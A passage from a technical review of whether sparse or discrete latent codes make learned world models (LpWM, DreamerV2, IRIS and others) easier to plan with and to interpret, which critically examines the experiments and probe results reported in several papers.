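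A ReLU can also make an entry useless, because if the entry is negative for every image, its output and gradient are always zero and training can no longer change it. LpWM avoids this by using the ReLU to compute the code and a smoother function, GELU, to compute the gradient. The team treats this as a safeguard, since a plain ReLU also trained without collapse. Having the zeros during training does matter. In the work on still images, rectifying a dense model's codes after training sharply reduced their accuracy.

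### Planning with smaller predictors

The one-hot construction showed that a sparse enough code can make the dynamics linear. Kuang and colleagues asked whether LpWM's much less sparse codes have some of the same benefit and allow a simpler predictor. They trained LpWM and LeWM with six types of predictor and with codes of 384 to 4,096 entries. The main test was PushT, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The table gives each predictor's size for codes of 384 entries and the difference in planning success.

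| Predictor | Parameters | LpWM's lead over LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer transformer | 25.8 million | about none |
| One-layer transformer | 5.6 million | about none |
| Linear map that varies with the state, then a nonlinear layer | 0.81 million | 36–45 points |
| Fixed linear map, then a nonlinear layer | 0.74 million | 24–57 points |
| Fixed linear map of the last three codes | 0.59 million | 11–23 points |
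| Fixed linear map of the latest code | 0.30 million | both models fail |

The advantage appears only when the predictor is strong enough for the task but not strong enough to work well with both codes. It did not appear in Wall, an easier environment where an agent moves through a doorway. Even the simplest predictor succeeded there nearly every time with both kinds of code.

The choice of dense model also matters. The team trained a second dense model with VICReg, which controls only the variances and correlations of the entries. LpWM beat it even with the six-layer transformer. The team hypothesizes that VICReg leaves too much of the distribution unspecified. If so, part of LpWM's lead over this model comes from how fully the penalty specifies the target distribution rather than from sparsity.

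The comparison with LeWM is careful in most respects. The team used the same encoder for both models, tuned both, and gave LeWM the same sorted-sample penalty as LpWM, with a Gaussian target. But LpWM's predictor ends with a ReLU and LeWM's does not, so the "linear" predictors in the table were linear only for LeWM. During planning, the program feeds each prediction back in to get the next, and a ReLU between the steps turns a linear map into a small nonlinear network. Some of the gain in the fifth row may come from this, but the ReLU can't be enough by itself, since the simplest predictor also had it and failed.

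The team also trained only one model per setting, so the variation between seeds is unknown. They tested each model on 50 episodes, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of about 7 points. The choice of episodes could explain a lead of 11 points but is unlikely to explain leads of 24 or more.

These results concern how easy the next code is to predict, and do not show that people can interpret the code. Linear dynamics stay linear when the code is rotated, so a code can be ideal for a simple predictor even when every entry mixes every factor.

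### Force zones in Piecewise

To study legibility, the team used a separate set of models with 192-entry codes and the six-layer transformer as predictor. They proposed that LpWM's codes are "mode-factored", meaning that the support (the set of active entries) indicates which regime the environment is in, such as free motion or contact, and the magnitudes of those entries describe the state within that regime.

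Their first test environment, Piecewise, has regimes by design. An agent moves around an open square room that consists of four or nine equal zones, and each zone adds a constant push to every movement:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\text{speed}\cdot a_t+b_{\text{zone}(p_t)}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's position and $a_t$ its action. In the room with four zones, each zone pushes the agent in a different one of four directions, 90 degrees apart, so the same action leads to different places in different zones. In one version of the room each zone has its own colour, and in another the zones are invisible and can be detected only from the agent's motion.

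The team compared supports using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of entries active in both codes by the number active in at least one. In the invented ten-entry example from the first section, the freely moving arm had the support {3, 6, 9} in two successive frames, so the index is 1. When the gripper touched the cube, the support became {2, 6, 9}. The index is then 0.5, because two entries are active in both codes and four in at least one.

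The team placed the agent at 400 positions on a grid and compared the support (the set of active entries) of the code at each position with that of a reference position. The overlap was high throughout the reference position's zone and dropped sharply at the boundaries, even in the room without colours. A linear probe given only the support identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy, as well as a probe given the full code. Probes for the agent's exact position did better with the magnitudes than with the support.

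The probe accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the zone is a function of the position. Every position belongs to the zone whose centre $c_i$ is nearest, and the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of

$$c_i\cdot p-\tfrac12\|c_i\|^2.$$

This is linear in $p$, so if a linear probe can recover the exact position from a code, a linear probe can also recover the zone. On PushT, Maes and colleagues used linear probes to recover the agent's location from LeWM's dense code with a correlation of 0.974 and the block's location with 0.986. A probe on LeWM's code would therefore probably identify the zones too. The LpWM paper's text reports zone results only for the sparse models, so it gives no matched dense result to compare with their 94–99%.

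The zone could also be readable from the support alone without any link to the dynamics, although this result seems more specific to sparse codes. Suppose each of the 192 entries were the ReLU of a random linear function of the position. Each entry would switch on or off across a straight line through the room, and the 192 lines could divide the room into as many as 18,529 pieces, each with its own support. The support would then locate the agent closely, and so reveal its zone. Probing the signs of LeWM's entries, or the support of an untrained encoder with a ReLU, would show how much of the accuracy comes from this effect.

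The map of overlaps is better evidence. With random lines, the overlap would decline gradually as the agent moved away from the reference position, with no abrupt change at a zone boundary. In the room without colours, the encoder could have learned the boundaries only from the prediction error, because single images look the same on both sides. So the support does seem to reflect the dynamics here. Each published map uses one reference position. A stronger test would take many pairs of positions the same distance apart and compare pairs within a zone to pairs that straddle a boundary. Running the same test on LeWM, using distances between codes instead of overlaps, would show whether dense codes also change abruptly at the boundary. They might, since distinguishing the zones would also reduce LeWM's prediction error.

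LpWM also planned better than LeWM in Piecewise when goals were placed randomly. In the four-zone room, LpWM reached 84.7% of these goals and LeWM 65.3% when the program replanned after every step. When it carried out all five planned steps before replanning, the figures were 59.3% and 36.0%. With nine zones, LpWM led by about nine points in both cases. When the goals came from recorded episodes, both models reached 99–100% of them. A large predictor therefore does not always cancel LpWM's advantage, although it did on PushT.

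However, LeWM may be at a particular disadvantage in rooms like this. Maes and colleagues found that it did worse than two rival dense models in a simple two-room navigation task, and suggested that a world with so few factors cannot easily fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. If that is right, a dense model with another regulariser might close part of the gap in Piecewise.

### Contact in the cube task

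Contact between gripper and cube is a natural candidate for a regime in OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, although the task was not designed to have regimes. Kuang and colleagues measured the change in support between consecutive frames as one minus the Jaccard index, and correlated it with the arm's motion, the cube's motion and contact. They then repeated the measurement on models trained with an added penalty on rapid changes.

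| Correlation of support change with | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of the arm's gripper | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Motion of the cube | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Contact | 0.05 | 0.61 |

(For the cube's motion without the penalty, the paper has 0.26 in a figure caption and 0.21 in the text. The difference doesn't affect the argument.)

Without the penalty, the support changed when the arm moved but barely changed on contact. The arm moves in nearly every frame and changes the image most, and LpWM's regulariser does not encourage the encoder to reserve changes of support for rare events, because it depends only on the distribution of codes and not on their order in time. The sparse code therefore did not mark the regime a person would have picked out in a realistic manipulation task, which counts against the simple claim that sparse codes make world models more interpretable.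 The team names this as a limitation of the basic model.

The additional penalty, which they call the temporal Jaccard loss, needs a version of the index that changes smoothly with the code, because training cannot follow a gradient through a count of active entries. For two non-negative codes $x$ and $y$ it is

$$J_S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i\min(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i\max(x_i,y_i)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The penalty is the average of $1-J_S(z_t,z_{t+1})$ over all pairs of consecutive frames.

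The invented codes show what it discourages.

| Frame | Active entries | Penalty for the step from the frame before |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moving freely | entry 3: 1.3, entry 6: 0.4, entry 9: 0.9 | – |
| A moment later | entry 3: 1.1, entry 6: 0.6, entry 9: 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Gripper touching the cube | entry 2: 0.7, entry 6: 0.6, entry 9: 0.9 | 0.55 |

For the first step, the smaller values at each position add up to 2.4 and the larger ones to 2.8. Their ratio is 0.86, so the penalty is 0.14. For the second step, the sums are 1.5 and 3.3, so the penalty is 0.55. The penalty is larger for the second step, where the support changes, but the first step is penalized even though its support stays the same. The penalty therefore discourages every fast change in the code, including changes in magnitude.

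That helps explain why it works. The regulariser still forces the entries to vary over the whole dataset, so the code can't become constant. The easiest way to satisfy both terms is to give more of the code to things that vary slowly. The cube's position is a slow factor because the cube lies still until the gripper moves it, while the arm's position is a fast one. Slowness and sparseness also worked together in Franzius and colleagues' model of place cells, which extracted the slow features first.

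Contact therefore emerged in this task because the team added a penalty that favors slow factors, and contact happened to involve one. The same penalty would make it harder to capture a regime that switches every few frames, such as a ball bouncing. The team tried zero and four higher strengths, and the correlation with contact rose as the penalty grew, but an engineer without contact labels would not know which strength to choose.

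The pattern also fits the idea of a mode-factored code only loosely. If the support represented contact as a regime, it should change when the gripper touches the cube, stay stable during contact, and change again at release. In the paper's illustrated episode, the support changed during contact, while the cube was moving. The correlation with the cube's motion was also higher, 0.80 against 0.61, which suggests that the support in the penalised model behaves more like a detector of cube motion than an indicator of the contact regime.

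None of these correlations has a counterpart for a dense code. LeWM's support never changes, but one could measure how far its code moves between frames or how many of its entries change sign. These measures would very likely follow the arm too. If LeWM were trained with a slowness penalty, they might also follow the cube, in which case slowness rather than sparsity would explain that correlation.

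The penalty did not reduce planning success on the cube task. This is only weak evidence that the penalty doesn't harm planning, because the goals were only 25 time steps away and the team warns that the task may be too easy to show differences between models.

### From the support to single units

All these tests treat the support as a whole. The zone probe uses 192 on-off values together, and the Jaccard index adds up agreements over all entries. The paper does not label any individual unit, test whether people can predict when a unit will be active, or match units to factors with a score such as the MCC. Finding out which zone the agent is in still requires a trained probe, as it does with a dense code.

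People probably can't read these codes by eye because too many entries are active at once. Even the sparsest code in the planning experiments, with an active fraction of 0.28, had about 108 of its 384 entries active at a time. The models in the interpretability tests had 192 entries and the same target, which would make about 96 active. SAEs on language models may also have 100 or more active latents, but out of a far larger dictionary. Describing one state of an LpWM model in words would mean combining almost a hundred descriptions.

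The target distribution discourages units that respond only to rare events. It is the same for every entry, and with $\mu=0$ it requires each entry to be active half of the time. A unit that is active only during contact, or only when the gripper drops the cube, would violate it. Lowering $\mu$ would allow rarer activity, and in the image models this reduced accuracy only slightly until the codes were very sparse. But all the interpretability tests used $\mu=0$. If sparsity makes codes more interpretable, they should become more interpretable as the active fraction falls. Comparing several values of $\mu$ would test this directly.

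The evidence for better planning and for better interpretability comes from different models. Sparsity improved planning on PushT when the codes had at least 384 entries and the predictor was small. The team looked for regimes in two other simulated environments, using models with shorter codes and the largest type of predictor. It remains unknown whether the codes that allowed small predictors to succeed on PushT are interpretable.

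The tests are also all correlational, so they don't show whether the predictor uses the information about the zone that the support contains. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) studied trained world models that combine several kinds of sensor, and tested both whether a linear probe could read a physical parameter from the code and whether the model's forecasts depended on that parameter. The forecasts did not depend on some of the parameters that the probe could read, and did depend on some that it could not.

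Piecewise would suit an intervention well because the correct answer is known. An experimenter could take the codes of two positions just on either side of a zone boundary, replace the entries of one code whose activity differs with their values from the other, and run the predictor on the edited code. If the support encodes the zone in a form the predictor uses, the predicted push should turn by 90 degrees while the agent's predicted starting point stays almost the same. For comparison, the same edit could be made on LeWM, using the entries that differ most.

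### A group penalty on still images

Hartman and Varshney (2025), in *SparseJEPA*, also added a sparsity penalty to a JEPA. Their model works on still images and predicts the codes of hidden patches from visible patches. It does not take actions as input, so it is not a world model in the sense used here. They argue that dense codes make such models "black boxes" and that sparsity makes the codes more interpretable.

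Their penalty sorts the influence of latent variables into groups. A matrix $W^{(g)}$ describes how the latent variables affect group $g$, and training adds

$$\lambda\sum_{g}\sum_{j}\big\|W^{(g)}_{\cdot,j}\big\|_2$$

to the loss, where column $j$ belongs to latent variable $j$. Because the penalty measures the length of a whole column, it tends to remove a variable's influence on a group completely or to leave it in place. It therefore encourages each variable to affect few groups. It does not require the variable to be inactive for any image, and a code that is nonzero everywhere could satisfy it.

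The experiments measure only how well a linear classifier performs on the finished code.

| Dataset | JEPA | SparseJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 40.0% | 45.4% |
| Places205 (scenes) | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| CLEVR (counting objects) | 59.1% | 62.3% |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 16.5% | 19.6% |

Linear classification accuracy rose on all four datasets, but the table has only one number per model and no error bars. The paper does not report how sparse the codes became, show what any variable or group responds to, or include a test of whether people can interpret them. A linear classifier, like a linear probe, can be accurate whether each unit represents one feature or a mixture of several, so the gain is not evidence that the codes are easier to interpret.

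Hartman and Varshney also offer a theorem stating that grouping reduces the statistical dependence between latent variables. Its proof relies on a lemma that assumes each group depends only on its own separate part of the data. A vision transformer's latent variables do not meet this condition because the model mixes information from all the visible patches. Even if they did, independent variables can still mix several underlying factors, as rotated Gaussian factors do. SparseJEPA thus claims interpretability without testing it.

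### Sparse task codes in Sparse-TD-JEPA

A more recent paper makes a narrower claim and measures it. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, worked on agents that learn from recordings without rewards and receive their task only later. The underlying method, TD-JEPA, does not predict the next frame. It learns to predict which features a given way of behaving will encounter over time. One of its encoders turns each state $s$ into a task code $\psi(s)$ of 50 numbers, and the method assumes that any reward is approximately a weighted sum of them:

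$$r(s)\approx\psi(s)^{\top}z_r.$$

Given a task as 10,000 states labelled with rewards, the program finds the weights $z_r$ by least squares and looks up the behaviour it has already learned for those weights.

Nakshbandi and colleagues suspected that dense task codes blur the inferred reward, because many entries have nothing to do with the task and still receive some weight by chance. They added one line to the training program, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The program first rescales every code to the same length, so the penalty cannot be satisfied by shrinking the code. It can only concentrate the code in fewer entries. The team measures this concentration by the effective dimension,

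$$d_{\text{eff}}(x)=\frac{\big(\sum_i|x_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

A 50-entry code has an effective dimension of 3 if three entries are equal and the rest are zero, and 50 if all the entries are equal. After rescaling, the penalty on a code equals $\sqrt{50\,d_{\text{eff}}}$. But small entries need not become exactly zero, so a code can have a low effective dimension and still be dense by the definition used here.

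The agents' average return rose from 661 to 714 on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, mostly walking and running. Their average success rate rose from 38.0% to 48.4% on 45 tasks from OGBench. The mean improved in all 13 groups of tasks, with five or ten training seeds each. Success at moving a single cube rose from 34% to 46%, although two older methods reached 74% and 79%. The agents received joint positions, joint speeds and other state variables instead of camera images, so the encoder did not have to find these factors in pixels.

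The penalised codes also gave a sharper inferred reward in the maze tasks. It peaked at the goal, while the reward inferred from dense codes stayed high across most of the room that contained the goal. The team then measured how closely the inferred reward followed the distance to the goal or, in the walking and running tasks, the true reward. The penalised codes did significantly better in six of nine groups of tasks, at nearly all labelled-set sizes from 10,000 upwards. In a button puzzle, the inferred reward showed no relation to the distance with either kind of code.

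A map of inferred reward is something a person can look at, and a sharper one may help to explain why an agent gets stuck. But the map depends on all 50 entries together. The paper's own mathematics shows that it carries no information about single ones. If a rotation $R$ turns every task code into $R\psi(s)$, least squares finds the weights $Rz_r$, and the inferred reward is the same as before:

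$$\big(R\psi(s)\big)^{\top}Rz_r=\psi(s)^{\top}z_r.$$

TD-JEPA's original training objective also has the rotation problem, since such rotations leave its value unchanged. Adding the sparsity penalty makes the objective depend on the rotation. However, merely rotating the same features onto sparser axes would have left every inferred reward and behaviour unchanged, so the improvement must come from the penalty changing the features themselves. The axes may also have become more meaningful, but neither the higher scores nor the sharper maps can show this, and Nakshbandi and colleagues leave what individual entries encode to future work.

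## World models with discrete codes

Discrete codes restrict a world model more than LpWM's continuous codes do, because each code must come from a finite set. A person could in principle go through that set and write down what each code stands for. Discrete codes are also older than LpWM's; DreamerV2 used them to play Atari games in 2020.

### Dreamer's one-of-many choices

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner et al., 2020) introduced DreamerV2, whose state has two parts. The recurrent state $h_t$ is a dense list of numbers that carries memory from one time step to the next. The categorical state $z_t$ has 32 groups of 32 entries. Each time step has four stages.

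1. A recurrent network computes $h_t$ from the previous $h_{t-1}$, $z_{t-1}$ and action.
2. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the current image and assigns a probability to each of the 32 entries in every group.
3. The program draws one entry per group according to these probabilities, sets it to 1 and sets the other 31 to 0.
4. A second network tries to guess the encoder's probabilities from $h_t$ alone, and training penalises the difference.

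When the model predicts ahead without images, it draws the categorical state from its predicted probabilities. The state has 1,024 entries, of which exactly 32 (about 3%) are active. A random draw has no gradient, so the program uses the drawn zeros and ones to compute predictions but treats them as the underlying probabilities when it computes gradients.

In an ablation on 55 Atari games, the categorical version beat one with dense Gaussian codes on 42 games, lost on eight and came within 5% on the other five. Hafner and colleagues wrote that they did not know why, but offered four hypotheses. One was that the categorical codes' level of sparsity "could be beneficial for generalization". The others were that these codes can represent several distinct possible futures, that their gradients are better behaved, and that they suit abrupt events such as entering a new room. All four hypotheses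 concern performance, and the ablation can't separate them because replacing the Gaussian codes changes all four properties at once.

### Vector quantisation in IRIS

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) presents IRIS, a world model that uses a learned codebook. In the configuration that Zhang later probed, the encoder turns a 64-by-64-pixel image into a four-by-four grid of 16 vectors. IRIS then replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 codebook entries. For example, if an invented codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2), the distances are 0.22, 1.20 and 1.91, so IRIS chooses the first entry.

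A decoder reconstructs the image from the 16 chosen entries. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook entries. A transformer treats the chosen entries as tokens and predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time from the earlier frames and actions. Micheli and colleagues call the result a "symbolic language", but these symbols only have to be useful for reconstructing and predicting images.

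Whether IRIS's code is sparse depends on how it is written. It is dense as 16 codebook vectors, but the same information can be written sparsely by replacing each vector with a 512-entry one-hot vector that marks which codebook entry was chosen. Only 16 of the resulting 8,192 values (0.2%) are nonzero.

### Separating sparsity from discreteness

In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) tested what makes discrete codes useful. They used Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent walks through gaps in walls or fetches a key to open a door. They trained a vector-quantised autoencoder, froze it, and trained two world models on its codes. One model received the codebook vectors, and the other received sparse, one-hot codes, which use zeros and ones to show which vectors the autoencoder had chosen. To measure accuracy,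 they ran the same policy in the real environment and in each model, and compared how often the agent reached each state over 30 steps. The model given one-hot codes was far more accurate.

Since both formats were discrete, discreteness alone can't explain the difference. Meyer and colleagues attribute it to the one-hot format being sparse and binary, but they note that their experiments don't separate these two properties. They also trained a model with sparse codes whose active entries could take intermediate values. In the harder environments, this model had trouble with the same rare events as the dense one, such as getting through the gap in the wall, so sparsity without binary values was not enough there. With larger predictors, the differences between all the codes disappeared, much as LpWM's lead on PushT did with a large transformer.

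The policy-learning results were more favourable to sparsity. When the layout of the key-and-door environment kept changing, agents earned an average reward of 1,324 per layout with one-hot codes, 1,033 with sparse continuous codes and 866 with dense ones. The team also varied the sparsity of the one-hot codes while keeping the model's size constant. Performance was best when one entry in eight was active, and sparser codes did worse.

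The format can make a large difference to a small predictor without making the codes easier to interpret. If code 17 stands for a closed door, its codebook vector does too, and anyone with the codebook can translate between the formats without error. Each codebook in this comparison had 64 vectors of 64 numbers, and if those vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can do equally well with either format.

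In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about one-hot codes. They point out that any two different one-hot codes are $\sqrt2$ apart, so if three codes stand for a low, middle and high gripper, the low code is as far from the middle one as from the high one. They also argue that inputs with many zeros can make neural networks harder to train. Their model instead builds its codes from pairs of numbers, the first with five evenly spaced levels and the second with three. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, these codes worked better than both one-hot and continuous codes.

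The two findings are compatible. Meyer and colleagues' codebook vectors were learned and may not have preserved any order, while Scannell and colleagues fixed the levels in order. Minigrid's states are also separate squares on a grid, while a robot's joints move continuously. An ordered code could be easier to read if each number tracked one factor, such as the gripper's height, because a person could then see the gripper rise from level to level. Scannell and colleagues compared performance and did not test this. In their code, zero is the middle level, so it doesn't mean that a unit is off.

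A third option is to weight the entries of a code without selecting one. *TD-MPC2* (2023) divides its code into groups and applies a softmax to each, so the entries in each group are positive and sum to 1. This favours a few large entries per group, but a softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the code is still dense. The softmax is used to keep training stable.

### A discrete version of the rotation problem

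Vector quantisation removes the original rotation problem, though a discrete code can still mix factors. Rotating the encoder's outputs and the codebook together leaves the nearest entry unchanged, so a code's identity doesn't depend on the axes.

Suppose the cube's position $c$ and the gripper's position $g$ each take one of ten values, numbered 0 to 9, and the code has two groups of ten entries. The first group shows $c$. The second shows $g$ in a separate code and the last digit of $c+g$ in a mixed code. If the cube is at 7 and the gripper at 5, the mixed code's second group shows 2. Subtracting 7 and adding 10 recovers the 5, so the mixed code loses no information, and it is as sparse as the separate code, with two of 20 entries active. But the second group's entry for 2 can mean any gripper position, depending on where the cube is.

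A sparsity measure can't distinguish these codes, but a linear probe can, unlike in the continuous case. If the two positions are independent and uniform, the probe's $R^2$ for the gripper is 1 on the separate code and 0 on the mixed one, because neither group in the mixed code contains any information about the gripper on its own and a linear probe can only add the groups' contributions. Dreamer's training may slightly favour the separate code when the next positions are uncertain, since the model predicts each group separately and mixing makes the groups depend on each other. This advantage disappears if $h_t$ already determines the next positions.

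Dreamer's dense recurrent state also makes the model harder to interpret, because it can hold information that is missing from the categorical state. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) describes an experiment with a Dreamer-style model whose observations combined a few slowly varying coordinates with a much more variable distractor. The coordinates were linearly recoverable from the observations with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, but the trained latent code did not contain them. Adding a component that had to predict the coordinates did not guarantee that they would enter the categorical state $z_t$. If the component could also read the recurrent state $h_t$, it could rely on that and leave $z_t$ to encode the distractor. A person who labelled all 1,024 categorical entries might therefore miss much of the information in the model.

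### The Crafter test

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether codes have consistent meanings. They trained an unmodified IRIS with 512 codes on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and recorded 127,434 transitions from 714 episodes. They then analysed each code the model used in an image.

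1. They masked the other codes and applied Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which parts of an image matter most to a chosen part of a network. This gave a heatmap for the code.
2. They cropped the image to the regions where the heatmap was high, leaving out very small regions.
3. They passed each crop through ResNet50, an image classifier trained on photographs, and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer.
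4. For each code, they averaged these activations over all its crops and measured how similar the individual crops were to the average.

The team discarded about 90% of the heatmaps because they were zero everywhere, leaving 205,231 heatmaps from 477 codes. For most codes, the crops were barely more alike than randomly chosen crops. Only a handful of codes were clearly consistent, including one each for stone, grass, water and the numbers in the player's inventory, though the water code had exceptions. Among the ten most consistent codes with at least 500 crops, only a few formed tight clusters, and some formed several clusters, as if the code had more than one meaning.

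The team also checked whether pairs of codes had a joint meaning. Two pairs gave very consistent crops, but the codes in each pair occurred together in only about 0.1% of the images. For one pair, all of these images came from a single episode, so the crops may have matched only because consecutive frames look alike.

Eaton and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The training objective requires the 16 codes to reconstruct the image together, but it doesn't require each code to represent one object. Because the network is deep, each encoder output depends on the whole image. A code may also have to represent everything in its part of the grid, such as a patch of grass beside water.

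This is good evidence that vector quantisation doesn't guarantee readable codes, since one counterexample is enough, but it is weaker evidence that the codes have no meaning. With 16 codes per image, the recorded transitions would give about two million heatmaps, so the team could analyse fewer than two codes per image. An empty heatmap may reflect a failure of Grad-CAM, because the decoder still receives the code. ResNet50 may also miss differences that matter in the game, since it was trained on photographs and the crops are small pieces of blocky graphics. Conversely, a rare code can score as consistent by chance, because a code with only one crop is perfectly similar to its own average.

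The study covers one model in one game, with no matched continuous model, so it can't show whether discrete codes are more or less readable than dense ones. For comparison, one could train the same autoencoder without quantisation, sort its outputs into 512 clusters, and run the same test on the clusters. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) proposes adding a similar discrete layer to models that are already trained. One could also swap one code for another and look at the decoded image to see what the code does without relying on a heatmap.

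### Codes that did match known factors

Discrete codes have matched nameable factors in simpler settings. In a grid world with four basic movements, *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) counted how often each learned code occurred with each movement and found a nearly one-to-one match. These codes describe changes between observations rather than the observations themselves. In a successful run, a few codes stood for short combinations of movements, such as right followed by down. When training favored short explanations more strongly, many codes did. This resembles absorption in sparse autoencoders, where one latent stands for two concepts.

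The grid world suited the method because it has only a few discrete movements. Outside world models, *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) shows images from an autoencoder with categorical codes. Switching the category in one group changed an object's colour or size, the camera angle or the background colour, while the other factors appeared to stay the same. However, this version of the autoencoder was semi-supervised and used the known number of values for each factor, such as two for the object's size. Categories can therefore correspond to factors when the designer supplies some of the structure, but neither DreamerV2 nor IRIS is given such structure.

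### Game state in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang used probes to compare a discrete world model with a continuous one, DIAMOND, which predicts the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang trained the probes on 10,000 frames per game to predict positions and scores taken from the game's memory. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes for Breakout, using the best layer of each model. A negative value means the probe did worse than always predicting the average.

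| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of about 0.97 for IRIS, which uses discrete codes, and 0.98 for DIAMOND, which doesn't. A model evidently doesn't need discrete codes to hold the state of a game in a linearly readable form. The ball is more informative here than the paddle or the score, which can't be used to test what the models learned because a linear probe can already read them from the pixels.

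IRIS and DIAMOND differ in architecture and training objective as well as in discreteness, so their near-tie doesn't isolate the effect of discrete codes. It also doesn't compare sparse units with dense ones, because the probes on IRIS read the dense vectors inside its encoder and transformer, not the one-hot choices. The encoder alone gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02. The information in DIAMOND was less evenly spread. A linear probe on one of its later layers scored −0.27, while a nonlinear probe on the same layer scored 0.91.

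Zhang reports results only for IRIS from shifting activations along a probe's direction. The size of the shift in one transformer layer correlated at 0.96 or more with the change in the next token's predicted probabilities. A shift along the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect as the same shift along the ball's. But a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also records how much the prediction changed rather than whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The interventions therefore provide weaker evidence that IRIS uses these directions to represent the paddle and the ball than the high correlations suggest.

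In a second set of interventions, Zhang replaced whole tokens. In Breakout, replacing the token for the region with the score and bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. The ranking of the 16 tokens by effect was nearly the same whether the replacement was zeros, an average or a random codebook entry. These results show which part of the image the predictions depend on, but not what the code there means. The link between tokens and places comes from the encoder's grid layout, which a continuous model could share.

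### Sparse circuits in DreamerV3

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) is a workshop paper on how a Dreamer agent stores and uses memories. Sobotka searched for small circuits that can do the task alone, and found that circuits with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters retained full task performance. Using these circuits to guide changes to the model, Sobotka altered the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average.

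This is closer to practical use than a probe score, because it gives a way to change what the agent does. But the 0.16% refers to parameters, so it measures how few connections the task needs rather than how few entries of the latent code are active. The abstract also mentions "sparse memory representations" without specifying whether they are in the recurrent or the categorical state. The categorical state is sparse by design, but the recurrent state, which carries memory between steps, need not contain any zeros. Small circuits may therefore depend little on the discrete code.

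The abstract mentions no comparison with a dense model such as the first Dreamer, which had Gaussian codes. That comparison matters because a search might find small circuits in either kind of model. Sobotka also found that using the circuits as masks, which switches off every parameter outside the circuit, could improve undertrained models. A circuit's good performance may therefore come partly from the search's selection of parameters and partly from how the original model worked. Challagundla and colleagues list a full-scale analysis of Dreamer with their software as work in progress.

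### Giving the codes their meaning in advance

A designer can fix the meaning of each code before training instead of leaving it open. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) do this for two grid-based games in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*. For each statement on a fixed list, such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2" or "there is a wall in row 1, column 3", their encoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how true the statement is. Hand-written rules replace the learned predictor. Under one rule, an agent that moves right ends up in the next cell unless that cell contains a wall.

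The encoder learns the individual statements from the rules and from a few labels per episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, rather than from a label for each statement. But the encoder can satisfy the rules in unintended ways. One rule requires that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there is a wall to its right. The encoder could satisfy this rule everywhere by never detecting an agent. To prevent this, the method stops the rule from changing the encoder's output for its "if" part, so training can adjust only the output for the wall.

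The model identified the concepts much more accurately than LeWM, including over long predictions, and planned more reliably. Andreoni and colleagues gave LeWM a separate vector for each grid cell and a reward at every frame, but not the rules. The comparison therefore shows the value of the rules and the labels together, not of a symbolic code by itself. The method also requires a deterministic, fully visible environment and a complete set of rules. A designer could write those rules for a grid game but would struggle to do so for a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects.

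A well-trained encoder of this kind would produce nearly sparse codes without a sparsity penalty, because the agent can be in only one cell at a time and most values would be near zero. A person could read the codes because the designer had assigned a statement to each entry, not because they are sparse.

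## Sparsity in transitions and dependencies instead of activations

The gripper always has a height and the cube always has a position, so a penalty on activity does little to separate such factors. Their changes and dependencies can still be sparse. The cube lies still in most frames, and a command that raises the gripper has no effect on a cube out of its reach. A world model could therefore be trained to use codes in which few entries change at each step, or in which each entry affects few other things, even if every entry is always nonzero.

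### When few factors change at once

In the example of the cube's position $c$ and the gripper's position $g$, the sum-of-absolute-values penalty can be applied to the change in the code between consecutive frames. Suppose the gripper moves by one unit in every frame and the cube moves by one unit in 10% of frames. The penalty for the separate code $(c,g)$ is 1.1 on average. For the code rotated by 45 degrees, it is $\sqrt2$ times the larger of the two movements, or 1.41 in every frame. The penalty on change is therefore lower for the separate code even if both positions are uniformly distributed, in which case a penalty on activations would be lower for the rotated code.

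David Klindt, who later led the work on the LeJEPA theorem, and his colleagues proposed this approach in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020). Zheng and colleagues list it among the methods that recover individual factors from how they depend on time, and point out that these methods need something other than stationary Gaussian dynamics. The LeJEPA theorem assumes that every factor changes by a Gaussian amount in every frame, so the changes look the same after any rotation.

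The approach therefore depends on how things move in the recordings. An object that usually rests and occasionally moves provides the sparse changes the approach needs, but a moving camera shifts every object in the image at once. In the example above, when the cube moves in more than 41% of frames, the penalty instead favours one unit for the average of the two positions and another for the distance between them. The cube might move that often in recordings that mostly show a gripper carrying it.

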